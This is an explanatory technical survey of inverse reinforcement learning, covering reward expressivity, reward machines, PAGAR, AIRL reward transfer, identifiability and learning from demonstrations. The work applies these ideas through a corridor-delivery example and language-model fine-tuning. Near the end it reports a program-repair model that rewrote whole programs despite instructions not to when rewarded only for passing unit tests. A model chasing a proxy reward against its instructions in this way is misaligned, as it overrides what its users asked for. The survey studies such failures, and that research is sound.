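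An agent can learn from a suitable reward when one exists. In a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping, Abel and colleagues picked two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones and used the program to design a reward. With that reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policies differed slightly from both on average. The experiment tests acceptability directly because it scores each learned policy by its distance from the nearest acceptable one.

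Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which building an agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write one reward that works in every building.

### Adding memory

A reward function can express the two-corridor task if the state includes which side the robot used first. The state "entering the second corridor" then becomes two states, one for a robot that came on the left and one for a robot that came on the right. A reward of 1 for staying on the same side gives LL and RR a return of 1 and LR and RL a return of 0. The earlier sum no longer applies, because the reward for going left in the second corridor can now depend on which side the robot used in the first.

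A policy must now specify an action for both versions of the second corridor, although the robot reaches only one of them. The set of acceptable policies has to allow any action in the version the robot doesn't reach. Abel and colleagues show that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats both of these counterexamples as limits on rewards that are Markov in the original state space, so enlarging that space can help. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards can't express an ordering of the corridor type but that reward machines can. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory that switches between a few internal modes as events happen.

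The designer has to know which part of the history to remember. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards based on the full history become hard to learn as the history gets longer. In a building with n corridors, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories by the time the robot enters the last corridor, but checking the matching rule requires remembering only the side used in the first.

Demonstrations can sometimes reveal that memory matters. They don't if the expert always walks LL, because a preference for the left explains the recordings perfectly. But if the expert walks LL on half the runs and RR on the other half, the absence of LR and RL is a strong clue. A maximum entropy method without memory uses only how often the expert takes each side in each corridor. Those frequencies are all 50%, so the method gives all four routes a probability of one quarter, and the resulting robot switches sides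 on half its runs.

Some newer methods infer the memory along with the reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) adds the history to the demonstrations and searches for the most probable reward machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) works out which trajectories are sufficient to identify a reward machine when the learner sees neither rewards nor labels for important events. The active version of the method requests extensions of particular trajectories, so it needs less data. The paper demonstrates the method on grid worlds.

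### Using more than one reward

A designer can also keep the original states and use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards. In the two-corridor task, two rewards are enough. The first gives +1 for left in the first corridor and −1 for left in the second, and the second reward is its negative. LL and RR have a return of 0 on both rewards. RL has a return of −1 on the first reward, and LR has a return of −1 on the second, so the rule "at least 0 on both" accepts only LL and RR.

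The rule works only for deterministic policies. A robot that tosses a coin in each corridor switches sides half the time, yet it also has an expected return of 0 on both rewards. The memory-based reward rules out this robot, because the robot's expected return is 0.5 and the acceptable policies get 1.

Several rewards are also useful when one requirement takes absolute priority. A building manager might refuse any increase in the risk of crossing a wet floor, however much time it saved. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which preferences need a two-part reward, with the second part mattering only when options tie on the first.

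### Aiming for an acceptable policy

A learner usually doesn't have a list of the acceptable policies. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) proposes a way to find an acceptable policy without that list and without first identifying a task-aligned reward.

They define a task by a set of policies Π, a non-empty subset Π_acc of acceptable ones, and a partial order in which no unacceptable policy ranks above an acceptable one. A reward function is task-aligned if every unacceptable policy has a lower return than the worst acceptable policy, which is Abel and colleagues' looser standard. They collect many candidate rewards under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best, and look for a policy that does well under all of them. If at least one candidate is task-aligned, any policy that ranks high enough under it must be acceptable.

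Their Theorem 1 makes this precise by counting policies. For a reward r, let N_r(π) be the number of policies whose return is at least as high as that of π. The candidate set contains every r for which N_r(πᴱ) ≤ k, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and k is large enough for the set to include a task-aligned reward. If some policy π* satisfies

N_r(π*) < |Π_acc| for every candidate r,

then π* is acceptable. The reason is simple. Under a task-aligned reward, all |Π_acc| acceptable policies beat any unacceptable one, so an unacceptable policy has a count of at least |Π_acc|. If k is also smaller than |Π_acc|, some π* is certain to pass, because the expert's own policy does.

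As printed, the count includes the policy itself, so N_r(πᴱ) is at least 1. But Zhou and Li also write that k can be 0 if the expert is the only optimum. Counting only the other policies removes the inconsistency and leaves the proof intact.

### Which routes the theorem certifies

The delivery task has two acceptable routes, so with the repaired count a route can be certified only if, under every candidate reward, at most one other route scores as high or higher.

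Suppose first that any reward is allowed and k = 0, so the candidates are all the rewards under which A is strictly the best. Route A passes with a count of 0. Route B fails because one candidate gives A, B and C returns of 2, 0 and 1, so both A and C beat B. The theorem certifies only the route the expert demonstrated. Setting k to 1 only adds candidates, so B still fails.

Now suppose the reward can depend only on the hazard features (goal and wet floor). A and B then always tie, so k must be at least 1. With k = 1, the candidates are exactly the rewards with a negative weight on wet floors.

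| Permitted rewards | k | Highest count for A, B, C | Certified routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | A |
| Any | 1 | 1, 2, 2 | A |
| Hazard features only | 1 | 1, 1, 2 | A and B |

The theorem now certifies both acceptable routes, A and B, and rejects C. The count as printed would have been 2 for both A and B, so the theorem would have certified neither.

The demonstrations are the same in every row. As with feature matching, B is accepted only because of the limits the designer places on the reward. The theorem also requires some idea of how many acceptable policies there are, which a learner who doesn't know the task can't be sure of. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small k and adjusting it based on the learned policy's performance, but this requires an independent way to judge performance.

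### PAGAR and its worst case

Counting policies is impractical when there are infinitely many, as there are once policies can be random. Zhou and Li therefore replace k with a number δ. Write U_r(π) for the expected return of π under r, and U_r(E) for the average return of the demonstrations. The candidate set becomes

R_δ = { r : U_r(E) − max over π of U_r(π) ≥ δ }.

In this version, δ is zero or negative, and the expert may fall short of the best policy by at most −δ. The practical version also includes an entropy bonus.

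Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), measures a policy's regret under each candidate:

Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π).

The protagonist is the policy that PAGAR will eventually deliver. The antagonist is a second policy, trained to be as good as possible under the current reward, which stands in for the maximum. PAGAR looks for the protagonist with the smallest worst-case regret,

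min over π of max over r in R_δ of Regret(π, r).

Here is the calculation for the three rewards from the delivery task.

| Candidate reward | Regret of A, B, C | Regret of B, C if A is closed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Goal-only reward | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A-bonus reward | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Worst case | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

With all corridors open, minimax regret picks A. If A is closed and the agent retrains with the same candidate rewards, it picks B, which is correct and better than the coin toss that the A-bonus reward alone would give. But as with averaging over a Bayesian posterior, this result depends on which candidates are included. Adding the mirror-image reward raises the worst-case regret of both B and C to 1, so the best policy is to toss a coin between them.

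### When worst-case regret leads to a bad compromise

Minimax regret can also introduce failures that the expert never showed. Suppose the reward uses the hazard features, with a wet-floor weight w of at least −1, and the designer sets δ to −0.1. The candidates then include weights up to w = 0.1, under which route C is slightly better than the expert's. If the protagonist takes C on a share q of its runs, its regret is q when w = −1 and 0.1 × (1 − q) when w = 0.1. Worst-case regret is lowest when the two are equal, at q = 1/11. The robot therefore crosses the wet floor on about 9% of its runs, because some candidate rewards favor wet floors.

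Zhou and Li's second theorem gives conditions that prevent such failures. Roughly, some policy must do very well under every task-aligned candidate, and its regret under every misaligned candidate must be smaller than the spread of returns among acceptable policies. The example violates the second condition if the requirement is never to cross a wet floor, because all acceptable policies then have the same return and the spread is zero. If the staff tolerated wet crossings on up to 20% of runs, the same policy would be acceptable.

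The condition also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing a task-aligned reward by 1,000 keeps it task-aligned and in R_δ but shrinks the spread by the same factor. The guarantee therefore holds only if the reward class excludes such scaled-down copies. Zhou and Li expect their conditions to hold more easily in tasks with a binary outcome, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, where aligned and misaligned rewards should differ more. This is plausible, but the delivery task also has a binary outcome, and it meets the conditions only if the requirement leaves some tolerance.

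Compromise can be an advantage in other tasks. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives an example in which the agent makes a single choice between two actions. The policy must visit each of two states with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. To succeed, the agent must choose the second action with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.66. Maximum entropy IRL puts all the reward on one of the states, and the optimal policy reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. PAGAR's optimal protagonist succeeds for every δ below 1.1. The largest possible δ, with the entropy term included, is about 2.8, and when δ is close to that maximum, PAGAR fails in the same way as ordinary IRL.

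No single reward could be task-aligned here. The expected return changes linearly with the probability of the second action, so it can't be higher at an intermediate probability than at both 0 and 1. Memory doesn't help, because the requirement concerns how often things happen across runs. PAGAR succeeds because some of its candidate rewards favor the first action and others favor the second, even though its theorems assume that one of the candidates is task-aligned. But someone still has to choose δ, and you can't tell from the demonstrations that 1.0 works and 2.7 doesn't.

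### Training with neural networks

In practice, PAGAR cycles through three updates. It first trains the antagonist on the current reward, then trains the protagonist on the same reward using trajectories from both policies. Finally, it changes the reward to widen the gap between the two policies, with a penalty if the reward fits the demonstrations less well than δ allows.

Estimating the gap directly from samples proved too noisy, so Zhou and Li derived two bounds on it and used approximations of those. With neural networks, no update is certain to find an exact optimum, so the theorems describe the algorithm's intended results but don't guarantee them.

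### What the maze experiments measured

Zhou and Li's most relevant experiments use small mazes whose layout changes every episode, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. In DoorKey and SimpleCrossing, the environment's own reward is zero unless the agent reaches the target. Zhou and Li hide this reward from the learner and use it only to score the finished policies.

The experiments combined PAGAR with GAIL and with VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use. With ten demonstrations, the PAGAR versions reached high scores in both mazes and needed fewer training steps than GAIL and VAIL alone. With one demonstration, PAGAR with VAIL again learned much faster than VAIL alone.

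They then tested whether agents could use ten demonstrations from the easiest SimpleCrossing maze to learn in two harder versions and in a different maze called FourRooms. PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn, which learns action values without a separate reward model. This is the paper's best evidence that PAGAR can find solutions the expert never showed, because a route from the original maze may not work in a new one.

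The maze score comes close to testing acceptability, since an agent that never reaches the target gets zero. But the paper reports average return, which mixes how often the agent succeeds with how much each success earns, rather than the share of policies that meet a stated requirement. The mazes also require only that the agent reach the target, so they don't test whether PAGAR avoids an outcome like the wet floor, where the agent reaches the goal in an unacceptable way.

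### What the running experiments measured

In the other experiments, simulated bodies learn to move. These experiments measure only the environment's default return, with no line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. When the agents could explore, PAGAR generally needed fewer training rounds to match the methods it built on. On the half-cheetah task, it needed about half as many rounds as GAIL and VAIL.

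This speed is weak evidence for using many candidate rewards. Zhou and Li set δ to its maximum for nearly all of the running tasks with GAIL and VAIL. They prove that, for margin-based IRL under ideal conditions, PAGAR with this setting has the same solutions as ordinary IRL.

In the offline experiments, the agents learned from fixed recordings of expert and random behaviour and couldn't explore. Zhou and Li added PAGAR to RECOIL, an existing offline method, and averaged the results over four random seeds.

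| Task | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The half-cheetah score rose the most, by 12.1 points, but this is less than RECOIL's spread of 17.62. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain is about 1.4 standard errors, against 3.1 for the hopper and 2.4 for the ant. The half-cheetah results also became far more consistent, which is a clearer change than the rise in score. The walker's average didn't change. The offline version replaces the regret calculation with a heuristic loss, so these results have little bearing on the theorems.

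### Later work on candidate rewards

No one appears to have independently replicated PAGAR, but later papers use similar sets of candidate rewards. For a single demonstrator, Kim and colleagues' set is essentially R_δ with a fixed scale. Fixing the scale removes the scaled-down copies that undermine Zhou and Li's condition. Kim and colleagues also prove that adding a demonstrator strictly shrinks the set if the limit on that person's loss is small enough compared with how often they do something new.

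Lazzati and Metelli choose a reward at the centre of the feasible set instead of planning for the worst-case reward in it. The two strategies can lead to different policies, but neither provides a way to distinguish B from C when the feasible set gives no basis for doing so.

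## How can the expert's intent be told apart from the outcome reached?

A learner can't work out from more recordings of route A that corridor B should rank above corridor C. It needs other evidence, which it can get by watching the expert in other circumstances, studying the expert's choices in tasks that allow more than one, or learning from an expert who is deliberately teaching.

The outcome of a run is what happened on it, for example, that the parcel arrived by way of A. Intent here means what the expert would do, or would accept from someone else, if circumstances changed. What the expert would do and what they would accept can differ, since an expert who would always pick A may be content with a robot that picks B. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a car that completes a parallel parking manoeuvre but boxes in its neighbours. The outcome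 is a parked car, but the intent also included leaving the other drivers a way out.

The three rewards from the delivery task show how changing the circumstances can separate intents. Assume that the true reward penalises wet floors in any corridor, and that taking a longer corridor reduces the return by 0.5 under every reward.

| Change to the building | True reward | Goal-only reward | A-bonus reward |
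|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or B | A, B or C | A |
| The floor in A gets wet | B | A, B or C | A |
| Corridor A gets longer | B | B or C | A |

In the unchanged building, an agent that breaks ties in favour of A behaves the same under all three rewards, so no number of successful runs would show which reward it had learned.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* builds a test on this idea. An algorithm learns from demonstrations in one version of a task and is then tested on variants that each change one aspect, such as the colour or shape of the blocks, the layout or the dynamics. A failure points to the aspect that the algorithm learned incorrectly.

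In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot learns the expert's intent as a short program that takes a description of a scene and returns goals, ordered subgoals and constraints for that scene. For example, one program puts the utensils in a pot upright and in size order, whichever utensils are on the table. A vision-language model proposes programs, and a planner scores each one by how rational the demonstrations would have been if that program were the intent. In new layouts with new objects, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning with a vision-language model alone after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. Some of the method's knowledge comes from what the vision-language model has already learned about what people usually want. Such a model might propose that wet floors matter, which no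 number of trips through A would show.

### Rewards that depend only on states

Testing a learned reward in a changed environment also exposes faults that have nothing to do with the expert's habits. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace one of them to potential shaping, which shifts reward in time without changing the best policy. Suppose action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a). A learned reward may then equal

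r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where r is the true reward and Φ can be any function of the state. The extra terms are harmless in the original environment, but they contain the old T. If the same action leads somewhere else in a new environment, they can change which policy is best.

Suppose the robot can go left, straight on or right, which lead to corridors A, B and C respectively. From the soft-optimal expert, AIRL without restrictions ideally learns a reward of −0.86 for left, −0.86 for straight on and −1.86 for right, the logarithms of the expert's probabilities. If builders then swap two doors so that left leads to C and right leads to A, the learned reward is still equal for left and straight on, so an agent that chooses between them at random crosses the wet floor half the time. Right, which now leads to the dry corridor A, still has the lowest reward. A reward of −1 attached to corridor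 C itself would still be correct after the swap.

Fu and colleagues therefore make the learned reward depend only on states. They prove that it then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the expert is soft-optimal, the true reward also depends only on states, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The learned reward can differ from the true one only by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Since neither reward depends on the action, this difference can't either, so all the states that can follow s must have the same Φ. Linked states therefore have the same Φ, and since all states are linked, Φ is constant.

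The delivery task doesn't satisfy the linking condition. The start links the three corridors to one another, but nothing links them to the goal. The goal's +1 could therefore be assigned to the corridors instead, making A and B worth 1 and C and the goal worth 0. Nobody would notice the shift until corridor A gained a street exit. An agent trained on the shifted reward would then have no reason to continue to the goal. If the robot could also wait in any state, corridor A could lead either to itself or to the goal, which would supply the missing link. Fu and colleagues mention such waiting moves as one way to meet their condition.

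However, restricting rewards to states doesn't keep the expert's habits out of the learned reward. Corridor A is a state, so the reward with a bonus for A depends only on states. The theorem excludes that reward only by assuming a soft-optimal expert, who would use B as often as A.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested the restriction in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to run forwards, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. In each task, they learned a reward in the training version, then used it to train a new policy in the test version. GAIL does not produce a usable reward, so they reused its trained policy. GAN-GCL is an adversarial method that compares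 whole trajectories. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the new policy came from | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
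| GAIL, policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. Rewards that included actions led the agent back towards the old path, which the wall now blocked. The ant scored well below what it achieved with the true reward, but it still moved forwards. It turned to face the way it was going and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant had run sideways.

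This is good evidence that a learned reward can lead to a solution the expert never showed. But neither task contained a tempting wrong solution like corridor C, so the experiments don't show whether the reward would have ruled one out. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when nothing changes. On the ordinary half-cheetah task, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with one that included actions. A state-only reward can't directly penalise effort, for example.

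### Doubts about the conditions

Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues don't say precisely what role the choice of actions plays in the linking condition. In an environment with only one action, after which any state may follow, all the states are linked, but watching the expert reveals nothing about its intent because it never makes a choice. Cao and colleagues repair the result by requiring either deterministic moves or enough actions with sufficiently different effects. The linking condition is then necessary and sufficient.

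Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite three later studies that found AIRL transferred poorly in practice and attributed this to an unrealistic linking condition or an unclear proof. Zhang and colleagues defend the framework and blame noisy training instead. They replace the linking condition with the requirement that the matrix P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P holds the transition probabilities under the optimal policy. They show that large random transition matrices almost always meet this condition.

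As stated, the new condition can't be sufficient. If the goal in the delivery task is a state that the robot never leaves, every route ends there, which gives P − I the required rank, yet the goal's reward can still move into the corridors unnoticed. Random matrices are also a poor model of a building, because they let almost any state follow any other. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice may still be sound. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then training on that reward in the new environment with an algorithm that reuses old data. They report that this transfers significantly better.

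### Watching the expert in several environments

However well the method works, watching an expert in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the expert's intent. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that watching the expert in more environments can resolve this ambiguity, except for differences between rewards that never affect behaviour, such as scale. A learner who can choose any environments needs only on the order of log(d/ε) of them to find a reward over d states to within ε.

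Amin and colleagues give a simple proof for a learner who can also add a known bonus or penalty to each state. In every state, the expert can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero. If the expert stays, the state's unknown reward plus the known bonus or penalty is at least zero. If the expert leaves, that sum is at most zero. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state's reward. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven tasks locate the reward of every state to within 0.01.

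A building manager could do something similar by paying the expert to change corridors. If A and B are equally good, any payment should be enough to get the expert to use B, while C would require more than 1. An expert who turns down 0.9 to use C shows that C is at least 0.9 worse than A, without anyone having to cross a wet floor. The method's weakness is that it assumes experts respond to every gain, however small. Someone with a firm habit might turn down a small payment for B as well.

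Most learners have far less control. Cao and colleagues study what can be inferred about a soft-optimal expert's reward from its behavior in two environments, or under two discount factors, when the reward is the same in both. Their formula gives the reward once the state values are known. Each environment has its own unknown state values, but the formula must give the same reward in both, so n states and k actions yield nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

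One experiment with 10 states and 5 actions fitted a reward to an expert with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. Every fit reproduced the expert's policy almost exactly, but none recovered the true reward. When the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 was added, the fits recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

Changing the discount factor wouldn't help in the delivery task. Every route reaches the goal in two steps and yields the same reward there, so discounting never affects which corridor the expert chooses.

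*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. For each action, the matrix I − γ₁T₁ is placed beside I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The results for all actions are then stacked. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as required. The condition also held in a 100-cell grid where the agent's moves were random 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

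Less artificial environments can fail the test because many contain something the expert can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then can't be identified from any number of experts. For example, if a robot can't affect the weather, its behaviour can't show how much it values sunshine.

The reward may not need to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in two environments is safe to use in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not further narrow the possible rewards. In a grid with random wind, four experts who had faced different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for any other distribution of wind, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 required for identification, but the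 reward still transferred to a more volatile economy. When the researchers also specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the data identified it exactly.

These results assume a soft-optimal expert, so they don't cover one who always takes A. They also assume that the expert's policy is known perfectly or nearly so. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of limited data. The usual procedure estimates a reward in the first environment and then treats it as correct in the second, so errors in the estimate carry over into the new policy. Solving both problems together removes the largest part of this effect, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. But the method first requires choosing one reward from all those that fit, by fixing the average reward of a reference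 policy in each state. If that choice is wrong for the new environment, better estimation won't correct it.

### Learning from surprises

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner with no control over its tasks. The expert has a fixed personal reward, such as a driver's standards of courtesy, and each task adds a known reward of its own, such as one for parking. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the result counts as a surprise, and the expert demonstrates what to do.

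The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the personal rewards still possible, and it acts on the reward at the centre. A surprise rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent then encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one, where d is the number of unknown values in the reward. When d = 2, each surprise removes at least 15% of the volume. The number of surprises is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) for any sequence of tasks.

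This bound suits the definition of intent well, because the agent only has to stop surprising the expert, which it can do without identifying the reward. If the same task keeps recurring, a single demonstration is enough, and the agent may never find out about corridor C. The bound limits the number of surprises but not their severity. The expert also has to examine every proposal closely enough to notice a bad one, preferably before the robot carries it out.

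### Free choices in arm reaching

When a task leaves part of the solution open, regularities in what people choose are evidence about their preferences. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) used such a task in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* to find out what cost people minimise when they move an arm. They asked people to reach from several starting postures to a vertical bar, where any point was a valid target. Many proposed costs agreed with earlier experiments, but costs that predict similar movements to a fixed point can predict different end points on the bar.

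The rival cost functions included hand jerk (the rate at which the hand's acceleration changes), joint acceleration, changes in torque, and mechanical energy. For a movement that starts and ends at rest and takes a fixed time, the minimum total squared jerk is proportional to the square of the distance. If the bar is a distance D away and the hand finishes at a height h above its starting point, the squared distance is D² + h². Minimising hand jerk therefore always predicts h = 0, a finish level with the start. Energy depends on the arm's weight and posture, so minimising it will generally predict a different height.

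People behaved consistently in each condition, although nobody had told them where to touch the bar. Berret and colleagues searched for the combination of costs that best reproduced the average movements, and found a mixture of the absolute work done by the joint torques and the squared acceleration of the joints. This counts against the idea that people minimise a single simple cost.

The study separates preference from requirement unusually clearly because the experimenters set the requirement themselves. An agent that treated the fitted cost as the expert's whole intent would rate an unusually high touch as worse, even though the instructions allowed it. Similarly, an expert who consistently uses corridor A may just find it slightly more convenient, and B may still be acceptable.

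### Demonstrations meant to teach

An expert who knows that someone is learning from them can choose, among equally good solutions, the one from which the learner can infer most. *Showing versus Doing* (Mark Ho, Michael Littman and colleagues, 2016) models this with a teacher who favours demonstrations that would lead an observer to infer the true reward. In the experiments, people changed their behaviour as the model predicted when asked to teach a task instead of just doing it. Standard IRL methods also learned better from the teaching demonstrations.

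The delivery task shows how much this can add. The candidate rewards are the true, goal-only and A-bonus rewards, plus a B-bonus reward that favours corridor B in the same way. All four have equal prior probability. The observer assumes a Boltzmann expert with a coefficient of 1, and the teacher has two runs to make the reward clear.

| Reward the teacher has in mind | Most informative pair of runs | Observer's probability for that reward |
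|---|---|---|
| True | A and B | 0.33 |
| Goal-only | C and C | 0.49 |
| A-bonus | A and A | 0.50 |
| B-bonus | B and B | 0.50 |

Every run in the table is optimal under the teacher's own reward, so the teacher gives up no reward by teaching. An observer who knows about the teaching can work out the second column and identify the reward with certainty after two runs, because each reward leads to a different pair of runs, while an observer who doesn't know is still unsure. Seeing A and B rules out the goal-only reward, since a teacher with that reward would have shown C, so the observer who knows about the teaching learns that C is worse without anyone going there.

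The observer's certainty depends on the expert and the observer making the same assumptions. If the expert goes through A out of habit but the observer assumes the expert is teaching, two such runs will convince the observer that the expert has the A-bonus reward.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats teaching and learning as a single game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The paper proves that a person who acts as if alone may do worse in this game than one who takes the robot's learning into account. The best joint strategies can include teaching by the person and active learning by the robot.

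### When the remaining rewards disagree

Sometimes a robot has to act in a new building while several rewards still fit the expert's behavior and no more evidence is available. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing approaches into three groups. One group picks any reward that fits, which works only with luck. Another prepares for the worst case, as minimax regret does, and can be too cautious. They prefer a policy that does best on average over the remaining rewards.

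The robot can find such a policy by planning with a single reward, the average of the remaining rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. When we average a policy's regret over those rewards, the best attainable return contributes the same amount for every policy, so policies differ only in their own average return. Because return is linear in the reward, that average equals the policy's return under the centroid.

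The centroid depends on how much weight each reward gets. Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally favors some policies, because they are optimal under more of these rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli change the boundaries of the set so that every deterministic policy has the same weight in the original environment, though this balance may not carry over to a new one. For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the rescaled centroid is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visited. For a soft-optimal expert, it is log π(a|s), the same reward that unrestricted AIRL ideally learns.

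A single recording of route A is enough to compute the centroid for the delivery task, but the centroid does not distinguish B from C. It also attaches reward to actions, which is the weakness Fu and colleagues warned about. After the builders swap the doors, the centroid still rewards going left, and the robot walks into C on every run. Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. When they reversed the effect of the arrow moves in a ten-by-ten grid, the average policy still tended to choose the expert's moves in the states the expert had visited. Repeating those moves makes sense only if the expert cared about the moves themselves rather than where they led.

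Averaging also works poorly when a requirement allows no exceptions. Suppose corridor A is closed and only two candidate rewards remain: the true one, in which C is wet, and its mirror image, in which B is wet. With equal weights, B and C tie at 0.5, so the robot has an even chance of crossing a wet floor.

Suppose the robot can ask a member of staff which corridor is dry, but asking lowers its return by 0.1. If it asks and then takes the dry corridor, its return is 0.9 under either reward. But under the average reward, both corridors are worth 0.5 whatever the answer, so asking appears only to lower the return to 0.4. A robot that plans with the average reward will never ask, whereas one that treats both rewards as possible while it plans, as in the cooperative game, will.

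## What happens with language models, where most tasks have many good answers?

Most requests to a language model have many good answers. Two proofs of a theorem can use different arguments, and two programs can pass the same tests without sharing a line. Expert texts often contain only one answer per request, so a model that learns from them is like the robot that has only seen corridor A.

In the simplest setup, the prompt is the state, the text that the model writes is the action, and expert answers are the demonstrations. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, use this setup and treat the whole answer as a single action. An unknown reward r(x, y) is 1 if y is a correct answer to prompt x and 0 otherwise, so the acceptable answers to x form the set

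σ(x) = { y : r(x, y) = 1 }.

Each demonstration shows one member of σ(x). The learner succeeds if it answers new prompts correctly almost as often as the expert, even if its correct answers differ from the expert's.

The usual way to learn from expert texts is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that makes the expert's text as probable as possible. It has good guarantees if the expert is known to follow one of a small number of policies. Joshi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because a policy also specifies how the expert chooses among correct answers. If a prompt has ten correct answers, the expert could be using any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 subsets of them. They assume instead that the reward comes from a small known class, and prove that maximising likelihood can then fail. If the expert is always correct, the number of demonstrations their own method needs grows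 only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and doesn't depend on how many correct answers each prompt has.

As with feature matching, the guarantee depends on limiting the possible rewards, here to a list that has to include the true one.

### How a reward comes to score resemblance

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 20, 45, 10 and 23, the target is 24, and the expert's answer is the first in this table.

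| Answer | Value | Change from the expert's text |
|---|---|---|
| (45 − 23) + (20 / 10) | 24 | None |
| 20 / 10 − (23 − 45) | 24 | Different order and signs |
| (45 − 23) + (20 − 10) | 32 | One symbol |

A reward for textual similarity gives a higher score to the third answer, which is wrong, than to the second, which is correct. Adversarial learning doesn't directly compare texts this way, but its discriminator can use any difference between expert and model texts, including length and formatting.

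In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to repair Python programs, using 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. They checked whether each repair was correct with unit tests. Separately, they measured how closely it resembled human repairs by counting how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it changed, since people usually change few.

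With only a discriminator as the reward, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. Rewarding it only for passing unit tests raised accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Damani and colleagues explain that the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit.

Their own method multiplies the two signals. A repair that fails the tests gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. D is always above 0, so every passing repair scores higher than every failing one. This makes the reward task-aligned for a single program, to the extent that the tests are correct. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, while the edits stayed close in size to human ones. But the method needs a correctness check, which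 demonstrations don't provide.

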